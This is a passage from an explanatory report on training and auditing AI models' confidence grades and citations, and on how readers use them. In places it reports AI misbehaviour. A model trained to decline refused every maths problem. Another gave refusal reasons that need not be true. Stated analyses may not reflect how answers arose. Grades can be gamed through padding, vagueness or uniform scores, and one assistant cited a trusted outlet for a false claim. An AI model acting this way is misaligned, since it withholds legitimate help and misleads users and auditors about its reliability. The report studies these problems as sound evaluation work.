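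Before training, Llama had a calibration error of only 6.0 points on the first set. But the correlation between its scores and the sentences' accuracy was 0.09, so the scores barely helped identify the false ones. Training raised the correlation to 0.57. A model can be well calibrated by giving every sentence the same score, if that score matches its average accuracy. To be useful, scores must also separate true claims from false ones, a property called discrimination.

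LoVeC uses a logarithmic reward, with a small bonus for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this reward led the model to write falsehoods and score them 0, or to write only safe platitudes, and found that its answers were as long and as accurate as before.

A single sentence can still contain several claims. Suppose an assistant writes "Alder County's clerk accepts postal ballots until 8 p.m., and the envelope needs no witness's signature" and gives the sentence a 5. The voter can't tell whether the 5 reflects doubt about the deadline, the witness rule or both. Splitting the sentence first would give each claim its own score but take more computing.

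### Training a model to decline

Sometimes the most useful response is "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value in between for declining. If declining earns 0.4, a model should in theory answer whenever its chance of success is above 40 percent. In practice, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way learned to decline every mathematics problem in its training set.

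Early in training, the model solved few problems, while declining earned 0.4 every time, so declining became more common. Once nearly all its attempts were refusals, there were hardly any successes left to reinforce. The researchers' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises the following sum for each problem, with d as the value of declining:

(1 − d) × log(probability of a right answer) + d × log(probability of avoiding a wrong one)

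The logarithm caused trouble when it was used to score stated confidence, but it helps when applied to how often the model succeeds. It falls steeply as a probability nears zero, so the rare right answers get a lot of weight and the model keeps learning from them.

The researchers trained a single model with five values of d, each paired with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter version answered 79.1 percent of problems incorrectly under the boldest instruction and 8.9 percent under the most cautious, while the share it answered correctly fell by only 3.1 points. If it answered every problem under the boldest instruction, about one in five of its answers was right, compared with two in three of those it gave under the most cautious.

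At the same error rate, GracefulRL also solved more problems than RLCR with a cut-off, in which the software withholds any answer whose stated confidence is too low. But it doesn't replace a probability, because a voter who receives an answer still can't tell whether it barely passed the model's threshold or the model was nearly certain of it.

### Rewards for citations

A user who is given only a probability has no source to check. RLCR would give the full reward to a model that stated the right deadline with complete confidence but cited the wrong page, because it scores only the answer and the stated probability. Training a model to describe its evidence requires a different reward.

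*DR Tulu* (2025), a system trained to write research reports, checks its claims in the same steps a person would. Software splits the report into claims and checks that each citation points to a text the system retrieved. A second language model then rates how well the cited text supports the claim, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the same model assesses whether it needed one.

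The judge's instructions affect how much credit a statement earns. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses a similar scale, a statement is fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the cited text. It is partially supported if more than half does, even if a small part contradicts the text. Suppose an assistant writes that the Alder County clerk accepts postal ballots for the November 2026 election until 8 p.m., and cites a notice that gives 5 p.m. The county, clerk, ballot type and election all match, so the statement could earn at least half credit, although the only detail the voter needs, the deadline, is wrong. *DEEPRUBRIC* also gives 40 percent of the citation reward for structure, so well-formed citations can earn 0.4 even if they support nothing.

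Both rewards concern citation support, only one of the five entries in an evidence grade. Two other projects train a model to choose the right evidence. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The model earns the full evidence reward only if it selects every relevant passage and no irrelevant ones. It also earns less for a correct verdict reached by a shortcut, such as declaring a claim supported after checking only one part of it.

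*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find sources. The model reads a passage from a scientific paper with a citation missing, searches for candidates and chooses one. It earns a reward only if it picks the paper that the author cited. Training needs no human graders because the answers come from published papers. But authors sometimes cite a review when they should cite the original experiment, and a different paper may support the passage just as well. The reward therefore teaches the model to copy authors' citation habits, including the bad ones.

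None of these four rewards accounts for how reliable the publisher is, how many independent origins a claim has or whether the document is out of date. A model trained on citation support alone could keep citing Alder County's 2024 notice for the 2026 deadline and earn the full reward. Combining the rewards would help, because RLCR's reward would be −0.81 if the model gave 8 p.m. as the deadline with 90 percent confidence. That penalty would push the model to lower its confidence or find a newer notice.

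Developers could probably build training material for the missing entries too. For example, they could collect newspaper articles that credit the same news agency, remove the credits, and reward a model for working out that the articles share one origin. They could use the dates of superseded notices in the same way. The provenance entry needs no training, because the software logs which pages the assistant opened.

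### Who decides what is true

RLCR requires checking whether each answer is right, but no answer key covers everything people ask an assistant. Checking is easy with HotpotQA, where software compares the answer with a key, and with mathematics problems that have numerical answers. Damani and colleagues kept only such problems for their mathematics training because errors in automatic marking could make training unstable.

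Some professions keep records that can supply the correct answers for this training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to suggest a diagnosis, state its confidence from 0 to 10, and decide whether to order another test. Hospital records of patients with four abdominal diseases supplied the correct diagnoses. Election results, court decisions and certified turnout figures could supply answers on other subjects, though often only months later.

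For most claims, the judge has to be another language model, and its errors affect the probabilities that the model being trained learns to state. Suppose the judge mislabels 10 percent of claims at random. If 95 percent of a certain kind of claim are true, the judge will mark 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent, as true, and the model being trained will learn to state 86 percent. This kind of error is fairly harmless, because people can check a sample of the judge's labels, estimate its error rate and correct the probabilities.

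A judge's errors do more harm when the model makes the same ones. Suppose a model makes 100 claims with equal confidence, and 80 are true. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model on 10 of the 20 false ones, it will mark 90 claims as true, and the model will learn to state 90 percent confidence. If the same judge also runs the final test, the model will appear perfectly calibrated.

LoVeC seems especially exposed to this, because in one version the judge was a frozen copy of the model in training. But the copy had Wikipedia pages or search results to read, which the model didn't have when it wrote the answer. Judging whether a page supports a sentence is easier than remembering the fact. The resulting scores were well calibrated when GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked them against the same kind of evidence. Zhou and Lin also found, in their work on panels of models, that reference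 texts removed most of the errors their models shared.

Two people also checked GPT-4o's labels on 312 sentences. The average of their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88, nearly as high as the 0.91 between the two people. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could compare a sentence with a text, but weaker evidence that the sentences were true, because an outdated page will mislead a careful person and a careful model alike. Important training labels therefore need the same tracing and corroboration as any other claim.

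### Calibration on new subjects

RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other subjects. If that error were all overconfidence, answers given with 80 percent confidence would be right about 59 percent of the time. After training on mathematics, the error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. LoVeC's performance fell much less when the subject changed, but its three test sets all asked for encyclopedia-style descriptions, so they were more alike than requests about a poem, a tax return and a county's ballot rules would be.

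Imperfect probabilities are still an improvement. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR's error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness. Caution also carries over to other subjects to some extent. GracefulRL's mathematics model declined more unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography when given a cautious instruction. On a measure that combines declining unanswerable questions with not declining answerable ones, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a similar Qwen model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

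More varied training should help, but extra training can also reduce accuracy. Before one round of mathematics training, Damani and colleagues trained their model on 500 examples of good analyses written with the help of another model. Its calibration error on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9 to 43.8 percent, perhaps because it had lost some of its earlier knowledge. The models behind leading assistants are far larger than any in these experiments and may generalise better.

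Until a developer has tested the assistant's calibration on a subject, the assistant could leave out the probability and show only the evidence. This would suit local rules, since each county's rules are practically a new subject. The voter loses little, because a link to the clerk's current notice is more useful than "80 percent".

### Whether a grade reflects how the answer arose

In RLCR, the model writes its answer first, then its analysis and confidence. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right and how well the confidence matches that result, so the analysis may not describe where the answer came from, even if it reads as though it does. A model can earn the reward by learning that it usually gets obscure dates wrong, without keeping track of how it produced a particular date.

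The experiments give some reason for doubt. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics without the 500 examples, the probabilities improved, but the analyses remained generic and often didn't mention any specific step of the solution. They also told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis and state only its confidence. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, far below the 0.37 of the model rewarded for correctness alone. Writing the analysis therefore helped a little, but the model's stated confidence came mostly from something it didn't write down.

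LoVeC's models could score sentences in a finished text about as well as sentences they were writing themselves. Such a score is closer to a reviewer's opinion of the sentence than to a witness's account of how he knows. The reasons the GracefulRL model gave for refusing need the same caution. In one refusal, it wrote that it was not confident of solving the problem "within the time allowed", but training rewarded it for declining whether or not that reason was true.

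An assistant's probabilities can be tested against outcomes even if the assistant can't explain how it produced them. In the same way, a weather forecaster who can't explain her method is still worth listening to if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance.

The description of the evidence is different, because a false description can send the user to the wrong place. A model may produce a date from memory and only then find a page to cite. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) treats citing during writing and citing afterwards as two methods, but a citation in a finished answer looks the same either way. The order doesn't matter to a user who opens the page and finds that it supports the claim.

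An experiment can show whether a cited page influenced the answer. A developer can replace the page with an altered copy and run the question again. If the assistant still answers 5 p.m. after the time in the clerk's notice has been changed to 6 p.m., the notice was probably not the reason for its answer. Rewarding a model for changing its answer when the evidence changes, and for labelling the claim "memory" when its answer stays the same, would train the provenance entry directly. The risk is that a model that follows every page it reads would be easier to mislead with a forged notice.

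## Testing whether the grades can be trusted

None of the researchers who studied the Admiralty Code counted how many B2 reports turned out to be true. An auditor can make this count more easily for an AI assistant, which produces thousands of checkable claims a day, by checking a sample of them.

### How to run an audit

The auditor starts by deciding which claims to cover, such as everything one version of an assistant told users in October 2026 about voting. A developer can draw these claims from its own records after removing personal details, but an outside body has to write its own questions and put them to the assistant.

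The auditor then picks claims at random within each grade, because a random sample of all claims might contain 300 marked 90 percent and only five marked 60 percent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends using stated confidence to sort answers into bands and counting only the checked samples as evidence of accuracy.

People check the sampled claims without seeing the grades, since someone who knows the assistant was 95 percent sure may stop looking too soon. They mark each claim true, false or undecidable, and a second person repeats some of the checks to measure how often checkers disagree. The checkers can also fill in the five evidence entries themselves, so that the auditor can count how often the assistant's entries, such as the number of independent origins, match theirs.

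An auditor should count undecidable claims separately from true and false ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 100 claims from biographies, in which 83 were supported, five were contradicted and 12 lacked enough evidence either way. The share of true claims is 94 percent if the auditor leaves out those 12, and 83 percent if all of them are false.

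Errors in the answer key or scoring software can make sound grades look wrong. The same study used an answer key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so a model that correctly gave eight, with high confidence, looked overconfident. Fixing such errors raised measured accuracy by three or four points. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' models on questions about a folder of invented financial documents and found that the scoring software had rejected "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more from 72 percent to about 50 percent.

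Finally, the auditor works out the share of true claims at each grade, then repeats the audit for other subjects and for every new version of the assistant. Grades that are reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. The predictions tracked the models' real accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how often a model would give the same answer again. A grade that tracks consistency will be high for any mistake that a model makes every time.

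Testers also need to repeat questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that people find easy. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeats and close variants.

### How many claims to check

The number of claims needed depends on the share the auditor expects to be true, p, and on the margin of error:

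claims needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and gives 95 percent confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would land within the margin. For a 90 percent grade and a margin of 3 points, the result is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² = 384.2, so the auditor needs 385 claims, or more if the grade is nearer 50 percent.

| Grade | Claims needed for a margin of 3 points | Claims needed for a margin of 5 points |
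|---|---|---|
| 95% | 203 | 73 |
| 90% | 385 | 139 |
| 80% | 683 | 246 |
| 60% | 1,025 | 369 |

Auditing all four grades to within 3 points takes 2,296 claims, or 11,480 for five subjects. At 15 minutes a claim, the five-subject audit would take 2,870 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. The next version of the assistant may arrive long before the audit is finished.

A much smaller sample can catch a badly inflated grade. If a 90 percent grade were accurate, fewer than one audit in 10,000 would find that only 35 or fewer of 50 claims were true. An auditor could check 50 claims per grade when a new version comes out and run the full audit only where something looks wrong. Small samples are less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. Sánchez rechecked 25 answers that the scoring software had accepted and found no mistakes, but that result is consistent with a false acceptance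 rate of up to about 13 percent.

The formula also assumes that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. If an assistant relied on Alder County's 2024 notice, it may have got the deadline, the address and the opening hours all wrong. Taking one claim from each answer avoids most of this problem.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, grades each as 80 percent likely to be true, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its grades don't help a user decide which claims to doubt. A second model also gets 80 of 100 right, but it grades 60 claims at 95 percent and 40 at 57.5 percent. In the first group 57 claims are true, and in the second 23 are. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and its grades are more useful. A user with time to recheck 40 claims would catch 17 of its 20 errors by choosing the claims with low grades. With the first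 model's uniform grades, rechecking 40 claims would catch eight errors on average.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, picks up this difference. With uniform grades it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For a calibrated grade q the average squared gap is q × (1 − q), so the other model scores 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.575 × 0.425, or about 0.126. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts:

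Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall share of true claims, and discrimination is the average squared distance between a and the share of claims that are true at each grade. For both models, miscalibration is zero and a(1 − a) is 0.16. Discrimination is zero for the uniform grades and 0.034 for the others, so discrimination accounts for the whole gap.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher grade than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the uniform grades and 0.78 for the others. Adding ten points to every grade leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC doesn't measure calibration. The usual calibration error has the opposite weakness, because a model can push it towards zero with uniform grades, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class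 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). An audit should therefore publish the full table of grades, or at least one measure of each kind.

Grades can also rank claims well while being far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62 percent on the 87 problems scored, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Still, its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved two of the 42 problems it rated between 50 and 59 percent, and three of the nine it rated 80 percent or higher. A mathematician could sensibly have started with the problems rated highest while ignoring the percentages themselves.

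Sometimes a model's confidence scores don't even rank its answers correctly from least to most likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess an author's age from the writing. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. This was a small case study of an unusual task, but a company that used one of those five models and sent only its low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have caught no more errors than by choosing answers at random.

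### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report. Most current figures therefore come from outside researchers, who use different tasks and measures.

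Sánchez's results are an example of an audit table. The models had to find answers in the full folder of documents, including irrelevant ones. The table covers the model whose confidence varied most usefully and the one whose confidence varied least.

| Stated confidence | Fable 5, answers | Fable 5, share right | GPT-5.6-sol, answers | GPT-5.6-sol, share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
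| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

In the top band, the stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 93.5 percent, nearly 5 points above its accuracy. The average for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was 98.4 percent, 17 points above its accuracy. There were only 41 different questions, each asked three times, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6-sol. Fable 5's gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.6-sol's probably isn't, though the strict scoring software may have exaggerated it.

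Anthropic's Claude models, which include Fable, also did well on other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) had models label texts and found a median calibration error of 6.6 points for Opus 5, 7.3 for Fable 5.1 and 7.5 for Sonnet 5. But *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that all eight of its models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images. Sonnet 5 was again among the better ones, with an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy. The largest gap was 59.6 points.

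*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models who had written a text. The Claude models tended to be underconfident. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in fewer than one in 200 answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in about one in 20. Its confidence averaged 43 percent, but only 5 percent of its answers were right.

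In *ConfidenceBench*, a broader but slightly older comparison, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its tie with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places is weak support for that. The results are stronger evidence that newer models aren't always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's earlier 2.5 models.

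Calibration errors are much higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Leading models had errors of 46 to 50 percent in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The errors are high partly because contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. One investigation also suggested that about 30 percent of the answers in the key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

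These figures depend on the task at least as much as on the model, so a product shouldn't be labeled with a single number. A voter, for example, needs to know how well a model answers questions about local election rules, which none of these tests measured.

### How grades go bad

Once users or customers pay attention to grades, developers have a reason to make them look good. The simplest failure is to give nearly everything the same grade, as army officers did with B2. When Sánchez supplied only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83 percent were right. Identical grades are fine if the claims are equally likely to be true, so the auditor should group the claims by something other than grade and compare how often each group is right. Despite the similar grades, GPT-5.6-sol got every question right when it needed two linked look-ups, but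 only 67 percent when it needed five.

Padding answers with claims that nobody would doubt can also make an assistant's grades look more accurate than they are. Suppose an assistant gives 100 claims about ballot rules a grade of 90 percent, and only 70 are true. If it adds 200 claims as obvious as "Alder County holds elections" and gives them the same grade, then 270 of the 300 claims are true, which matches the grade exactly. The sign of padding is that the number of claims per answer grows while the claims that answer the user's question don't improve. Auditors can guard against this by marking which claims answer the question before they see the grades, and reporting on those claims separately.

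A model can also get better grades by being vague. If the deadline is 8 p.m., "The clerk stops accepting ballots in the evening" is true, and a generous checker would accept it even if the deadline is 5 p.m. Warning signs include a drop in the number of dates, names and amounts per 100 claims and a rise in the share of claims that can't be decided. Before looking anything up, the checker can write down what finding would prove the claim false. If no finding would, the claim shouldn't count as correct.

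A grade may also be based on an audit of an older version of the model. The studies above that tested Anthropic's Fable all came out between September and November 2026, yet they covered Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A grade based on an audit of Fable 5 may still be accurate for Fable 5.2, but someone has to check. Users can spot this problem if the assistant shows the version and date of the audit next to its own version. If the versions differ, the probability should carry a warning until the auditor has checked at least a small sample from the current one.

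### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has begun to build a public record of this kind. For its October 2026 report, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They manually annotated the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Their five criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and cites good sources, and civic responsibility covers balance and avoiding the spread of misinformation.

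Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several described rules that applied in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

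Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, which is plenty for finding answers that change. The sample is less useful for measuring general accuracy, because 70 answers to the same question are not independent tests. With 22 questions and an accuracy of about 90 percent, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points. The benchmark also scores only answers, not grades. Full Fact could test calibration with little extra work by asking each chatbot for a probability with every answer and comparing those probabilities with the staff's verdicts.

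Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full. The October report includes the questions and model answers, so outsiders can dispute a verdict. But developers can also tune their products to published questions. Even if they don't try to, an auditor's own work can affect the results. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often by citing Full Fact's own fact-checks. Those chatbots would score better on the same questions without becoming more reliable on anything else. Keeping some questions private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, and replacing the published ones regularly would help with both problems.

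### Who should do the auditing

Developers are in the best position to run a large audit. They have users' real questions and the activity logs, they know exactly which version gave each answer, and they could check thousands of claims for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model. But they also have the strongest reason to choose a flattering sample, and they have seldom published calibration results. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems, and that those auditors could not be embedded in the companies.

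Fact-checkers and journalists already know how to check claims, but their tests are small. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends reporting only combined results by saying that the whole industry has the problem. That may be fair to the companies, but it doesn't help users choose a chatbot. Larger tests are possible when organisations work together, as broadcasters from 18 countries did for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). But broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, so they too have an interest in the result.

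A regulator could force companies to hand over logs and announce new versions, which no charity can do. In Britain it would have few detailed rules to work from. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, has pointed out that regulation there currently rests on principles. A regulator that decided which political claims were true would also have a dangerous power. Brendan Carr's attack on NewsGuard shows how readily officials and raters come into conflict.

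The best arrangement is probably to divide the work, as many countries do with company accounts. The developer would keep the records, and an outside auditor would draw the sample, check the claims and publish the table. The regulator would require the audit and punish companies that withheld or altered records, but would not rule on individual claims. The regulator should also have a say in choosing the auditor, because an auditor the developer can choose, pay and replace has a reason to be lenient.

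## Whether readers use grades and citations well

An accurate grade helps only if it leads readers to check doubtful claims or at least trust them less. Nobody seems to have studied how people use a full evidence grade. But assistants have shown citations for years, and researchers have tested warnings and confidence labels on thousands of people.

### How often people open the sources

In the British survey that Reeves describes, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI overview and 37 percent for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for the Association of Online Publishers, whose British members lose income when readers don't click.

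Browsing records give a much lower figure. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 adults, as Muscat (2025) reported in *STUDY: Fewer clicks on links with an AI summary*. People clicked on a source cited in an AI overview on 1 percent of visits to pages with an overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ipsos counted people while Pew counted page visits, many of them probably for trivial searches.

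Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, provide better evidence because their experiment recorded both what people said and what they did. They gave participants medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some had apparently read just the link titles. Survey figures are therefore probably too high, including those in *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (Simon and Nielsen, 2025), where about a third of people in six countries said they consistently click source links.

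People don't check references much even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22 percent of the time and clicked them about 12 percent. They still gave most assistants more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the larger studies.

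A low click rate doesn't necessarily mean readers are careless, since few people need to verify a film's running time. None of these studies measured how often people open the source when a claim is false and believing it would be harmful, which would be more useful to know than the click rate.

### What makes people check

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly, and watched them use the chatbots. Its report, *Where Information Comes From*, gives no percentages because such interviews can't show how common a habit is. CNTI's staff wrote the report, and CNTI's regular funders paid for it.

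The interviewees checked an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Reporters similarly rely on their sources until they find a reason to doubt them. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's football schedule, and another that every linked article dated from early 2024. Both spotted the problem because they already knew the subject. A voter who has just moved to Alder County wouldn't recognize an old ballot deadline as wrong, so the stakes would be their only reason to check it.

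Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 39 percent said they double-checked answers because the subject was important. Nearly 95 percent said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Several of the researchers worked at the time for Meta, which makes an AI assistant.

CNTI's interviewees most often checked answers by comparing two chatbots, but in the survey this was one of the least common methods, well behind searching the web and reviewing the assistant's sources. The survey is better evidence of what most people say they do. Comparing chatbots is a weak check because models make many of the same errors.

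### Citations that nobody reads

Most of CNTI's interviewees took the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references had as much effect as real ones.

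In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ten questions of their own and rate each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. One citation raised the ratings as much as five did. For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with ones from other people's questions, and these answers got lower ratings than answers with relevant links.

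The experiments' results may differ because an invented reference can look plausible, while a link about gardening under an answer about the moon looks wrong as soon as the reader points at it. Participants in the second experiment pointed at a citation for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. When they pointed at a random link, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking therefore seems to remove the extra trust readers give an answer because it has a citation, when that citation is bad. But participants may have checked the answers they already doubted, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

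Even the relevant links in that experiment played no part in producing the answers. The software searched Google for ChatGPT's finished text and attached the top results. Participants still trusted the answers with links more.

A familiar name has a similar effect. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026), the companion article on the Ipsos survey, reports that more than 90 percent of people trusted an answer if they completely trusted the source it cited. The share fell to about 25 percent when they felt neutral about the source and about 10 percent when they completely distrusted it. This finding benefits publishers, who would like AI companies to pay for their names. It is also a reason for caution, because an assistant can attach a trusted name to a false claim, as Meta AI did with Le Point. In the survey, 37 percent of people didn't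 know that AI tools sometimes fabricate information or sources.

### Putting doubt into words

An assistant can tell readers when it is unsure. Kim and colleagues tested such statements on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. One group had no assistant. The others saw answers from a search assistant that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

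People using the assistant got 63.9 percent of the questions right when its answers had no hedges. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" raised it to 67.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows where the first-person hedges helped.

| What the participant saw | Participants' accuracy when the assistant was right | Participants' accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
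|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| An assistant that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| An assistant that sometimes hedged, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| An assistant that sometimes hedged, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

People without the assistant were the most accurate overall, at 74.2 percent. They searched the web for 93 percent of the questions, compared with 19 percent in the group whose assistant never hedged. The assistant had largely replaced checking, which was harmful because the assistant's answers were wrong half the time.

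Hedging an answer lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. By these figures, a hedge helps only if the answer has more than a 26 percent chance of being wrong (3.0 ÷ [3.0 + 8.4]). If an assistant is wrong one time in ten and hedges at random, each hedge lowers a reader's expected accuracy by about 1.9 points (0.9 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 8.4). The figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is rough, but it shows why hedging everything is a bad policy. Hedges that fall mainly on wrong answers should do much better, so calibration and discrimination matter.

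Participants were also less willing to use an assistant that hedged in the first person, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the assistant that never hedged. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64 percent with "I believe it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". The figure was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure", though most people would struggle to say which is stronger. That gap may be chance, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

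When an assistant's answer doesn't indicate how uncertain it is, readers can't tell for themselves. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities models internally assigned to their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. The models' probabilities were much better calibrated. People who read the standard explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, people's estimates improved.

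### What readers make of a confidence label

Warren and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments. They showed each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right. Others were badly wrong, and advised watering the plant every day, multiplied instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer, some people saw a label for high or low confidence, a figure of 85 or 30 percent, or source icons with or without a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

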